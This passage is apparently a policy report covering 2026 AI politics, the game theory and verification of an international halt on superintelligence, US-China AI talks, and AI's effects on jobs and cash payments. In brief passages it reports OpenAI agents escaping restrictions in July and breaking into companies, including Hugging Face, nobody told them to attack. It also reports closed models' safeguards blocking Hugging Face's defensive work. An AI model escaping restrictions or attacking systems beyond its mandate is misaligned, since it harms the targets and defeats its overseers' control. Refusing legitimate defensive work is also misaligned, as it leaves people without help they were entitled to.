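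Many other candidates backed by Leading the Future won, because it spent most of its general election money on safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, warns that such victories inflate a group's success rate. The losses are also an imperfect measure of opinion on AI, because Democrats won control of Congress, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans. Public First also lost in Florida, where it spent $857,000 on Moskowitz's opponent. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and the results for both networks support his view.

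### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, may change society enormously, but over decades. A lab can train a better model in months, but a hospital then has to buy it, test it, retrain its staff and satisfy its insurers. Factories needed about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners had to redesign them around many small motors instead of one steam engine.

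Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence by itself brings power. The people who deploy an AI system decide what it can reach, and they can restrict its permissions, log its actions and require a person to approve important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, for example with stronger software defenses and better reporting of incidents, than keep powerful models in a few hands. Concentrating the models would let fewer outsiders study them, and one failure could affect everybody.

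Hospitals and factories may well adopt AI as slowly as they predict, but events in 2026 have weakened other parts of their case. They expected AI to far outperform people at relatively few real tasks, but by September an OpenAI model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in mathematics. AI has also spread very quickly inside the labs, where it writes most of the code, and slow adoption elsewhere doesn't delay that work.

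The July escape is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because OpenAI had restricted its agents and the restrictions failed. They could fairly call this an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies, but their argument would then depend on companies applying those remedies faster than the models improve, which has become harder.

### The harms already here

The 2023 pause letter began by citing a paper on the dangers of large language models. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, promptly criticized the letter. They said it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power. They asked for transparency and for rules that hold companies responsible. It would be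 wrong to count them as allies of Andreessen, because they did not ask anyone to build AI faster.

A pause on stronger models would have done little for people already harmed by the way existing AI systems were built and used. In January 2023 Time reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labeling violent and sexual text to help make ChatGPT safer. In 2020 the Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a face recognition program wrongly matched his photograph.

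Gebru and her colleagues were right that these harms need their own remedies. Their dismissal of future danger is less convincing now, because AI agents have since broken into companies that nobody told them to attack. They could still reply that OpenAI, which built and tested those agents, is responsible for the break-ins.

They also feared that talk of catastrophe would distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but they stayed just as worried about present harms, which still concerned them more than extinction did. We cannot learn from an online experiment whether legislators have time for both. The main bills now before Congress concern frontier models and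 would probably not have helped Williams, because the police used a much simpler program.

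## Whether a halt could be enforced, and what it would change

Many opponents of a halt say it would fail even if it were a good idea, because a country that stopped would lose to one that didn't. They assume the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Whether it is one depends mostly on how dangerous racing is.

### When a country should want to stop

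Suppose two countries can each race to build superintelligence or halt, and one of them is certain that the other has halted. Its best choice depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that racing ends in catastrophe
- V, the value of winning the race safely
- L, the loss from a catastrophe
- S, the value of a joint halt, in which both countries keep the AI they already have

If the country races, it can expect (1 − p)V − pL. If it halts, it gets S. Halting is therefore better when

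p > (V − S) / (V + L).

With V = 10, S = 4 and L = 50, the threshold is 6/60, or 10 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, racing is worth 7 and the country should race. At 20 percent, racing is worth −2 and the country should halt, even though it would face no competition if it raced. The threshold depends heavily on L. If the catastrophe is human extinction and L is 500, it falls to about 1.2 percent.

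If the other country races, halting no longer removes the danger, because a catastrophe would reach both countries. Suppose they are evenly matched, the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and the risk is 20 percent whether one country races or both do. Halting alone then has an expected payoff of −10, compared with −6 for joining the race. Each country should therefore halt if the other halts and race if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A race between both countries is much easier to avoid here than in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side gains by breaking an agreement it believes the other is keeping.

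The lower a country thinks the risk is, the more it must trust its rival before halting. In this example, a country that puts the risk at 20 percent should halt as long as it thinks there is less than a 60 percent chance that its rival is secretly racing. If it puts the risk at 11 percent, just above the threshold, that chance has to be below about 12 percent. Countries that are only slightly worried therefore need very good inspections.

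### A model with a leader and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues extend this kind of game to two states that may not be evenly matched. In their model, a state that races moves faster than one that pauses, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses makes its superintelligence completely safe. The model also includes how much the loser gets and how predictable the winner is.

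For evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds for the cost of a catastrophe, in multiples of the value of a safe win:

| Assumptions | A joint pause can hold above | Pausing is best even if the rival races above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, outcome fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 30 percent of the prize, outcome fairly predictable | 0.8 | 5.9 |

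Between the two thresholds, the states are in an assurance game. Unpredictability helps a pause because it reduces how much a state can improve its chance of winning by cutting corners.

A clear lead makes the states' interests diverge. If the winner takes everything and the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, the leader should pause on its own once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good, because it would still probably win. The laggard should keep racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between the two thresholds, the leader pauses while the laggard races, an outcome the paper calls "subversion". It resembles what American officials fear from China.

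Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, although they think the room for one is limited at present. Their model's assumptions favor pausing, however, because a state that pauses can still win. The model has only two states, each of which acts as a single person would and chooses once. They concede that adding more states would probably leave less room for a moratorium.

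Its evidence that governments are becoming more worried is also thin. It relies mostly on American polls, summits, and the Biden executive order that Trump later revoked, which reveal little about how China's leaders see the danger. A government that expected a 15 percent chance of human extinction would surely put the cost above 8.9 and halt development regardless of what its rivals did. No government has halted, so they evidently think the risk is lower or the catastrophe less complete.

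### What inspectors could see

Training a frontier AI model is hard to hide. The leading models of 2026 take roughly 10^27 arithmetic operations to train. To finish in 100 days, a lab would need more than 100,000 of the best 2023 chips running at full speed, which would draw well over 100 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and grid operators know who uses that much electricity. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest details. Governments could therefore record new chips as they leave the factory.

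*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes finding chips from checking what known chips are doing. Checking is harder because a data center running a model for customers looks much like one training a new model. Inspectors would need to enter the building or have tamper-resistant devices installed on the chips, and either method could expose commercial and military secrets.

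The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has written the most detailed draft of a treaty. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The limit for the ban is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. It would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, because training it took about four times the permitted number of operations.

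Under the proposed halt, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so anyone cheating would have to wait that long or collect many more chips. Intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, power use and whistleblowers. People could go on using today's models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as those in self-driving cars.

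MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the proposal's first article to that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on outsiders, but would not have to enforce it themselves. Those measures would start with diplomacy and sanctions. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher's talk on the proposal, also discusses destroying a violator's infrastructure. Such a threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent.

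### What would escape them

The biggest weakness of any limit on computing is that algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that initially took the 16 unmonitored chips two years would take them under three months after two years of progress, and about nine days after four. A single discovery can also bring a large gain without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

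For this reason the draft includes the research ban that Yudkowsky and Soares call for. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce the ban with interviews and whistleblower programs, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, which gives inspectors something physical to monitor. It also suggests banning work on decentralized training, which could spread a large run across many small sites.

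The same paper predicts that AI will automate much of this research, and this automation has already started. A secret project that relies on AI agents needs fewer human researchers, so fewer people could report it. But running the agents takes many additional chips, which inspectors might find. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the treaty, but without it the limits on chips would lose most of their effect within a few years.

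The treaty has only a partial exit plan, though some critics who share MIRI's fears complain that it has none. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a globally monitored project to continue development. But they leave the details open, and they expect that the halt might last decades. It would be hard to keep a coalition together for that long without a clearer idea of how the halt would end.

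Others doubt that the Chinese government could enforce a treaty even if it wanted to, since local officials often protect businesses that bring in money. In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, which, like AI training, runs on racks of specialized chips. China's measured share of the world's mining fell to about zero that summer but was above 20 percent again by September, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. A large secret training run would be harder to spread across many sites, though, because its chips have to exchange results constantly, while mining machines can work independently.

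Governments could also misuse powers to track chips and question scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that racing is worse, because it could leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts that it is coming would see little benefit in accepting the surveillance.

### Weights that are already public

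No treaty can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. After a halt, everyone would still have the open-weight models published before it began, and these are getting close to the best models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

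If only American labs stopped, a Chinese developer might match today's best public models within about three months. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected a halt by the United States alone to gain about six months. Neither figure is a forecast of who would reach superintelligence first. The leading labs have stronger models that they haven't released. Developers who are catching up can learn from the leaders' published methods and their models' answers, so they would probably slow down if the leaders stopped.

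Banning open-weight models would make a halt easier to enforce, but it would also take away models that defenders may need. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to an open Chinese model. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, described this to the UN Security Council in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Delangue considers control of AI by a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

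### What piles up during a pause

Even a halt that everyone obeyed might do harm when it ended. According to the overhang argument, chips and ideas pile up during a pause and labs then use them all at once. Suppose the world's supply of AI chips doubles each year while algorithms become three times as efficient. If governments stopped only large training runs, after two years a lab could start a run worth

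2² × 3² = 36

times as much as its last one. Without the pause, that growth would have come in stages, and researchers could have studied several generations of models along the way. With it, they might go from a model they understand to one far beyond it in a single step.

Supporters of a pause can reply that an overhang would not make the dangerous model arrive earlier than it would have without a pause. Faster progress afterward would cancel some of the delay, but safety researchers would still get the time during the pause.

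The overhang would also be smaller if the halt covered more than training. If researchers made no progress on algorithms, the factor of 36 would fall to 4. It might fall further if investors bought fewer chips, although companies would still want chips to run the models they already sell. Local moratoriums on data centers reduce the overhang from chips but not from algorithms. The six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023 covered neither chips nor research, but at the rates above it would have left an overhang of only about 2.4 times.

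Governments could also lift a limit gradually. If they doubled the permitted size of a training run every three months, labs would need more than a year to use up a 36-fold overhang. But inspections would have to continue throughout, and each country would still worry that the other might jump ahead. The overhang argument therefore gives governments a strong reason to plan how a pause would end before they start it, but less reason to reject a pause.

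### Earlier halts

A moratorium on nuclear tests ended this way. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, but they had no inspections or binding agreement. The Soviet Union secretly prepared new tests and resumed testing on 1 September 1961. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

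The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 lasted much longer. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, all of which other countries could detect from a distance. It allowed underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Soviets offered up to three a year and the Americans wanted seven. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. A 1996 treaty would ban all tests. It has never come into force, but only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. By 1996 the leading powers had already done more than a thousand tests and could maintain their weapons without more.

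A rival can detect a huge AI data center from abroad, much as it could detect an atmospheric nuclear test, but work on algorithms can stay as hidden as an underground test. The 1963 treaty is therefore an encouraging precedent for limits on large training runs. However, its negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which they could not verify, and a treaty on superintelligence could not safely leave out algorithms.

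Biologists have stopped some of their own research without inspectors. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that became stricter as experiments became riskier. The halt held because few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public money, and waiting delayed a scientist's work by only some months. It was also clear that the halt would end when the meeting wrote the rules. Few laboratories develop frontier AI too, but they have private investors and hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

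People have had little temptation to break the bans on human cloning. Many countries adopted them after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and there has been no confirmed case since. Cloning mammals often fails and can produce sick animals, and hardly anyone badly needs a cloned child. Norms are less secure where scientists see more to gain. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, despite a broad consensus against it, and a court in China sent him to prison. The gene editing required only one small laboratory, whereas a frontier model still requires an enormous data center.

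When only some countries halt a technology, it can keep spreading in the others, as happened with genetically modified (GM) crops. The European Union approved no new GM crops from October 1998 to May 2004. The halt lasted because sellers needed official approval, several governments refused to give it, and many shoppers did not want the food. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delays at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but European farmers still grow very little of these crops. The halt had much less effect elsewhere, and the area planted with GM crops worldwide rose from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004.

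Europeans who wanted to keep GM crops out of their own fields succeeded, and a town can likewise keep out a data center. But a local ban would not protect people who fear superintelligence, because a catastrophe elsewhere would reach them too.

### Washington and Beijing

An effective halt would need both the United States and China, and their governments have only recently begun to talk. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The two governments held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

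Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first talks in New York in September. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. A summit in Washington then ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The difference is that the White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, where Beijing's uses "AI".

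Trump and Xi described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, with Trump beside him, Xi said that AI should always stay under human control. Xi also wants looser American controls on chips, and other governments share his suspicion of those controls. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan belongs to an AI cooperation organization that China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

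When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved (Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Such a rule would also be far harder to check than a limit on training, since an inspector cannot easily tell whether an officer or a program chose a target.

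The two governments have announced no limits on training, chips or research. But the incident channel resembles the start of the staged version of MIRI's treaty, in which countries build confidence and share information before accepting any limits. At the Security Council, Amodei likewise suggested starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify it.

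Bessent insisted that the military understanding would survive competition between the two countries, but he also said American labs must keep their lead. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting. The most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy is the H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them because China is trying to build its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind. Until it catches up, inspectors could track most of the world's advanced chips from a handful of factories. But export limits make China's own chips more attractive to Chinese companies, and a treaty made after China caught up would also need inspectors inside Chinese chip factories.

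## Whether workers are losing income to AI, and whether payments would help

Sanders, Altman and Amodei talk about sharing AI's wealth because they expect AI to take income from workers. By late 2026, AI had probably made it harder for some young Americans to get a first office job, but there was little sign that it had cost workers as a whole much income. Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost about nine times what Sanders's fund could pay out.

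### How automation can raise or lower pay

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a collection of tasks and use "displacement" for the loss to workers when a machine takes over a task. Two other effects help workers. Automation makes goods cheaper, so customers can spend more on things that people still make. New technology also creates tasks that at first only people can do, such as programming computers.

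Suppose an economy has ten tasks, each of which earns $10. People do six and machines do four, so workers get $60 of the $100. AI then takes over one of the six, and does it so cheaply that total income rises to $110. If the tasks still earn equal amounts, each earns $11, and workers get $55 for their remaining five. Now suppose a new task appears, such as checking the AI's work, and people do it. Eleven tasks now share the $110, so workers again earn $60 for doing six of them.

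Workers' total pay has recovered, but their share of income, the labor share, has fallen from 60 percent to about 55. The labor share can therefore fall without making workers as a group poorer, though those who lose old tasks may not be the ones who get new ones.

New tasks do not always appear fast enough to offset the work lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987 automation reduced American demand for labor by about 0.5 percent a year, and new tasks raised it by about as much. Over the next 30 years, automation reduced demand by 0.7 percent a year, and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent.

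### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI is already displacing people comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's clients from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up. Software development and customer service are among the more exposed.

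Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI.

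The gap can widen without anyone losing a job, since a graduate who becomes a paramedic instead of a programmer means one fewer young programmer and one more young paramedic. The 19 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent, and employment at all ages rose by about 6 percent.

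Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms, or allow for remote work and interest rates. But when they allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt graduates, or AI may be especially good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also acknowledge in a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

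Government records show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve's interest rate increases may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. The timing is a reason to doubt that AI caused the rest, because hiring dropped almost immediately and few employers had reorganized their work around a chatbot by early 2023. Technology companies were also cutting back then after hiring heavily during the pandemic, though Tucker finds the pattern in most sectors.

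Young workers in exposed industries fared about as badly after earlier recessions, which is a bigger problem for anyone who blames AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) applies the same kind of comparison to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, measuring young workers' employment in exposed industries relative to older workers and other industries. This relative employment fell by about 16 percent in the recent period, compared with 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–09 recession, both before generative AI. Employers in these industries may simply hire fewer beginners whenever they become cautious. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions and seem not to have this time, and the recent decline happened while the economy was growing.

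The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI is unlikely to be driving the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

Studies of individual employers conflict on whether AI is reducing early-career employment. One study cited by Meng and Chen found that firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of junior staff. But in Denmark, the decline in young people's employment was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged employees to use AI.

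Many researchers have found no clear effect of AI on employment in exposed jobs as a whole, but this does not rule out substantial job losses. American workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours. Meng and Chen (2026) re-estimate two of the employment studies in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* and calculate that both could have missed the effect even if employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts. Two percent of American employment is about 3 million jobs. The reported time savings also suggest that chatbots have not yet replaced many more people than that, although surveys of workers may miss AI agents that work unsupervised.

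AI is probably part of the reason young people are struggling in jobs exposed to AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is largest where AI does the work instead of assisting. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how much AI contributes.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month.

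The count includes only announced cuts that companies attributed to AI. It misses companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, which seems to account for most of the decline in young workers' employment. It may also include cuts that had little to do with AI. An executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to blame AI because investors are more likely to welcome that explanation. Other companies may cut staff to pay for AI that does not yet do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoff announcements, suggested in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the workers.

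The monthly figures also vary too much to track what AI can do. Employers cited AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, and for only 1,265 in October. AI did not get worse at the work between those months, so a few large announcements, or a change in what companies tell the public, would better explain the difference.

Using a model meant to count more than announced job cuts, Goldman estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. Over a year, that would be less than one in a thousand American jobs. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above their usual trend, but few laid-off graphic designers can take those jobs.

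Goldman expects AI to have a much larger effect later. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically held off on automation layoffs until downturns. If they do so again, these layoffs could rise above the low numbers of 2026 in the next recession.

Older workers are at more risk from layoffs than the payroll study might suggest. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers are taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over are suffering most. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements that the harm to people dislocated by earlier technologies could be "large and persistent". Even a small number of layoffs can therefore cause a lot of hardship.

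### Unemployment and wages

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, lower than any of the rates at which Anthropic's plan would introduce new support. But it fell that month because about 178,000 people left the labor force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The labor force shrank by 1 million over the year, a decline that retirement and lower immigration can cause even without AI.

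AI's effect may be hard to see in the unemployment rate, which counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. A graduate who gives up looking and returns to college lowers the rate. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the drop in employment mainly to fewer people moving directly from outside the workforce into a job, not to layoffs. It finds only a slight effect on overall unemployment so far.

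Hiring is weak. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The economists Rodgers and Kassens call this a "low-hire, low-fire" economy. They link about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, CIO Dive reports. That is a different problem from AI doing young people's work, and training would help more with it.

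Workers' real hourly pay fell by about 0.7 percent over the year, because wages rose by 3 percent and prices by 3.7 percent. If AI were the main cause, pay should have fallen most in the jobs most exposed to it. In the ADP data, however, the adjustment so far has been in employment rather than base pay.

### The shrinking labor share

Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything that people and companies earn from production in the United States. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of that income.

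A second official measure leaves out farms and government and counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay. It was also at a record low in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

Most of the fall in workers' share happened before generative AI existed. On the second measure, the share peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

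Economists have proposed several causes for the decline in workers' share of income. Manufacturers moved work to countries with lower wages, unions lost members, and earlier machines and software replaced factory and office workers. In many industries, a few very profitable companies with relatively small staffs took business from competitors that spent more of their income on wages. *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), from the Boston Fed, considers both market power and technology as explanations for the latest fall. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that productivity has grown surprisingly fast, but that the economist Gregory Daco says those gains predate AI.

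AI can also lower the labor share without replacing anyone. Nvidia earns enormous profits with a small staff for its size, which raises total income without changing other people's pay. To attribute a decline to displacement, economists would need to find that the labor share fell most in industries where companies use AI to replace people.

Sanders could reply that the cause hardly matters. If owners receive a growing share of national income and most families own little stock, a public fund would spread the gains whether they came from AI, monopoly or foreign factories. This is a good argument for sharing profits in general, but a weaker one for taking half of every large AI company while taking nothing from profitable banks.

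### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has about 267 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost

267 million × $1,000 × 12 ≈ $3.2 trillion a year,

or nearly 10 percent of the country's $33 trillion economy. The $350 billion a year from Sanders's fund would come to about $1,300 for each adult, or $109 a month.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders bases the fund's starting value of $7 trillion on "current valuations". The promised payment of a little over $1,000 per person is consistent with the arithmetic, because it is annual and children also receive it. A headline in Reason described the payment as $1,000 a month, which is about 12 times the promised amount.

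To pay every adult $1,000 a month from a 5 percent payout, the fund would need about $64 trillion, or nine times its starting value. If it grew at a rate g each year after making its payments, it would get there in

ln 9.15 ÷ ln (1 + g) years.

That is about 33 years at 7 percent growth, 16 years at 15 percent and 10 years at 25 percent. For the payment to keep its buying power, the growth would have to be on top of inflation. If the fund still owned half of the AI companies, they would then be worth about $128 trillion, more than all the companies on American stock exchanges were worth in 2025.

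Economic growth would make a tax-funded payment easier to fund. If output doubled, the same $3.2 trillion would be less than 5 percent of output. The net cost would also be smaller than $3.2 trillion, because a lawyer who received $12,000 and paid $12,000 more in tax would cost the government nothing. The payments could replace some existing benefits, though people who depend on those benefits might then gain little.

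Even so, $12,000 a year is less than a full-time job at the federal minimum wage pays. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, and the $350 billion from Sanders's fund is about 3 percent of that. If AI took away more than 3 percent of wages, the fund could not replace all the lost wages even by paying only people who had lost income.

Payments could be much larger if they went only to people who had lost their jobs. If Goldman's one in 11 workers, or about 15 million people, were all out of work at once, the fund could pay each about $23,000 a year. But officials would have to decide who had lost a job to AI, and employers' statements would be unreliable evidence. Most of the young people in the ADP study would get nothing, because they weren't laid off.

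### What happens when people get cash

Researchers have tested regular cash payments in several countries, though never as a replacement for wages lost to AI.

| Program | Who received money | Payment | Period | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Illinois and Texas | 1,000 adults aged 21 to 40 with low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years, from 2020 | One to two hours a week less |
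| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month | 2 years, from 2017 | No clear change in the first year |
| Mein Grundeinkommen, Germany | 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years, from 2021 | No clear change |
| GiveDirectly, Kenya | Adults in 195 villages | About $22 a month, or about $500 at once | 2 or 12 years, from 2018 | No overall fall, but more self-employment |
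| Alaska | Nearly all residents | Usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year | Since 1982 | More part-time work, no fall in employment |

OpenResearch, a nonprofit, ran the American trial that Altman helped to fund. It chose recipients at random and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues first reported in 2024 that the payments reduced employment by 2 percentage points and recipients' other income by about $1,500 a year. In a revised paper, they put the reductions at 3.9 points and $2,000. Recipients' other income fell by about 18 cents for every extra dollar they received. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure and did not find better jobs.

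The recipients spent about $310 a month more than the control group, with the largest increases for food, rent and transport. They were less stressed and better able to afford food in the first year, but these gains had faded by the second. Sarah Miller and colleagues found no improvement in physical health, even in blood tests, although recipients got more medical care.

The Finnish government let recipients keep the money if they found a job, so working paid better for them than for other unemployed people. Jouko Verho and colleagues (2022) found that this made no significant difference to days worked in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefits, and the effect of that change is hard to separate from the effect of the payments. In a survey, recipients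 reported better mental health and more satisfaction with their lives than the control group, but only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the control group responded.

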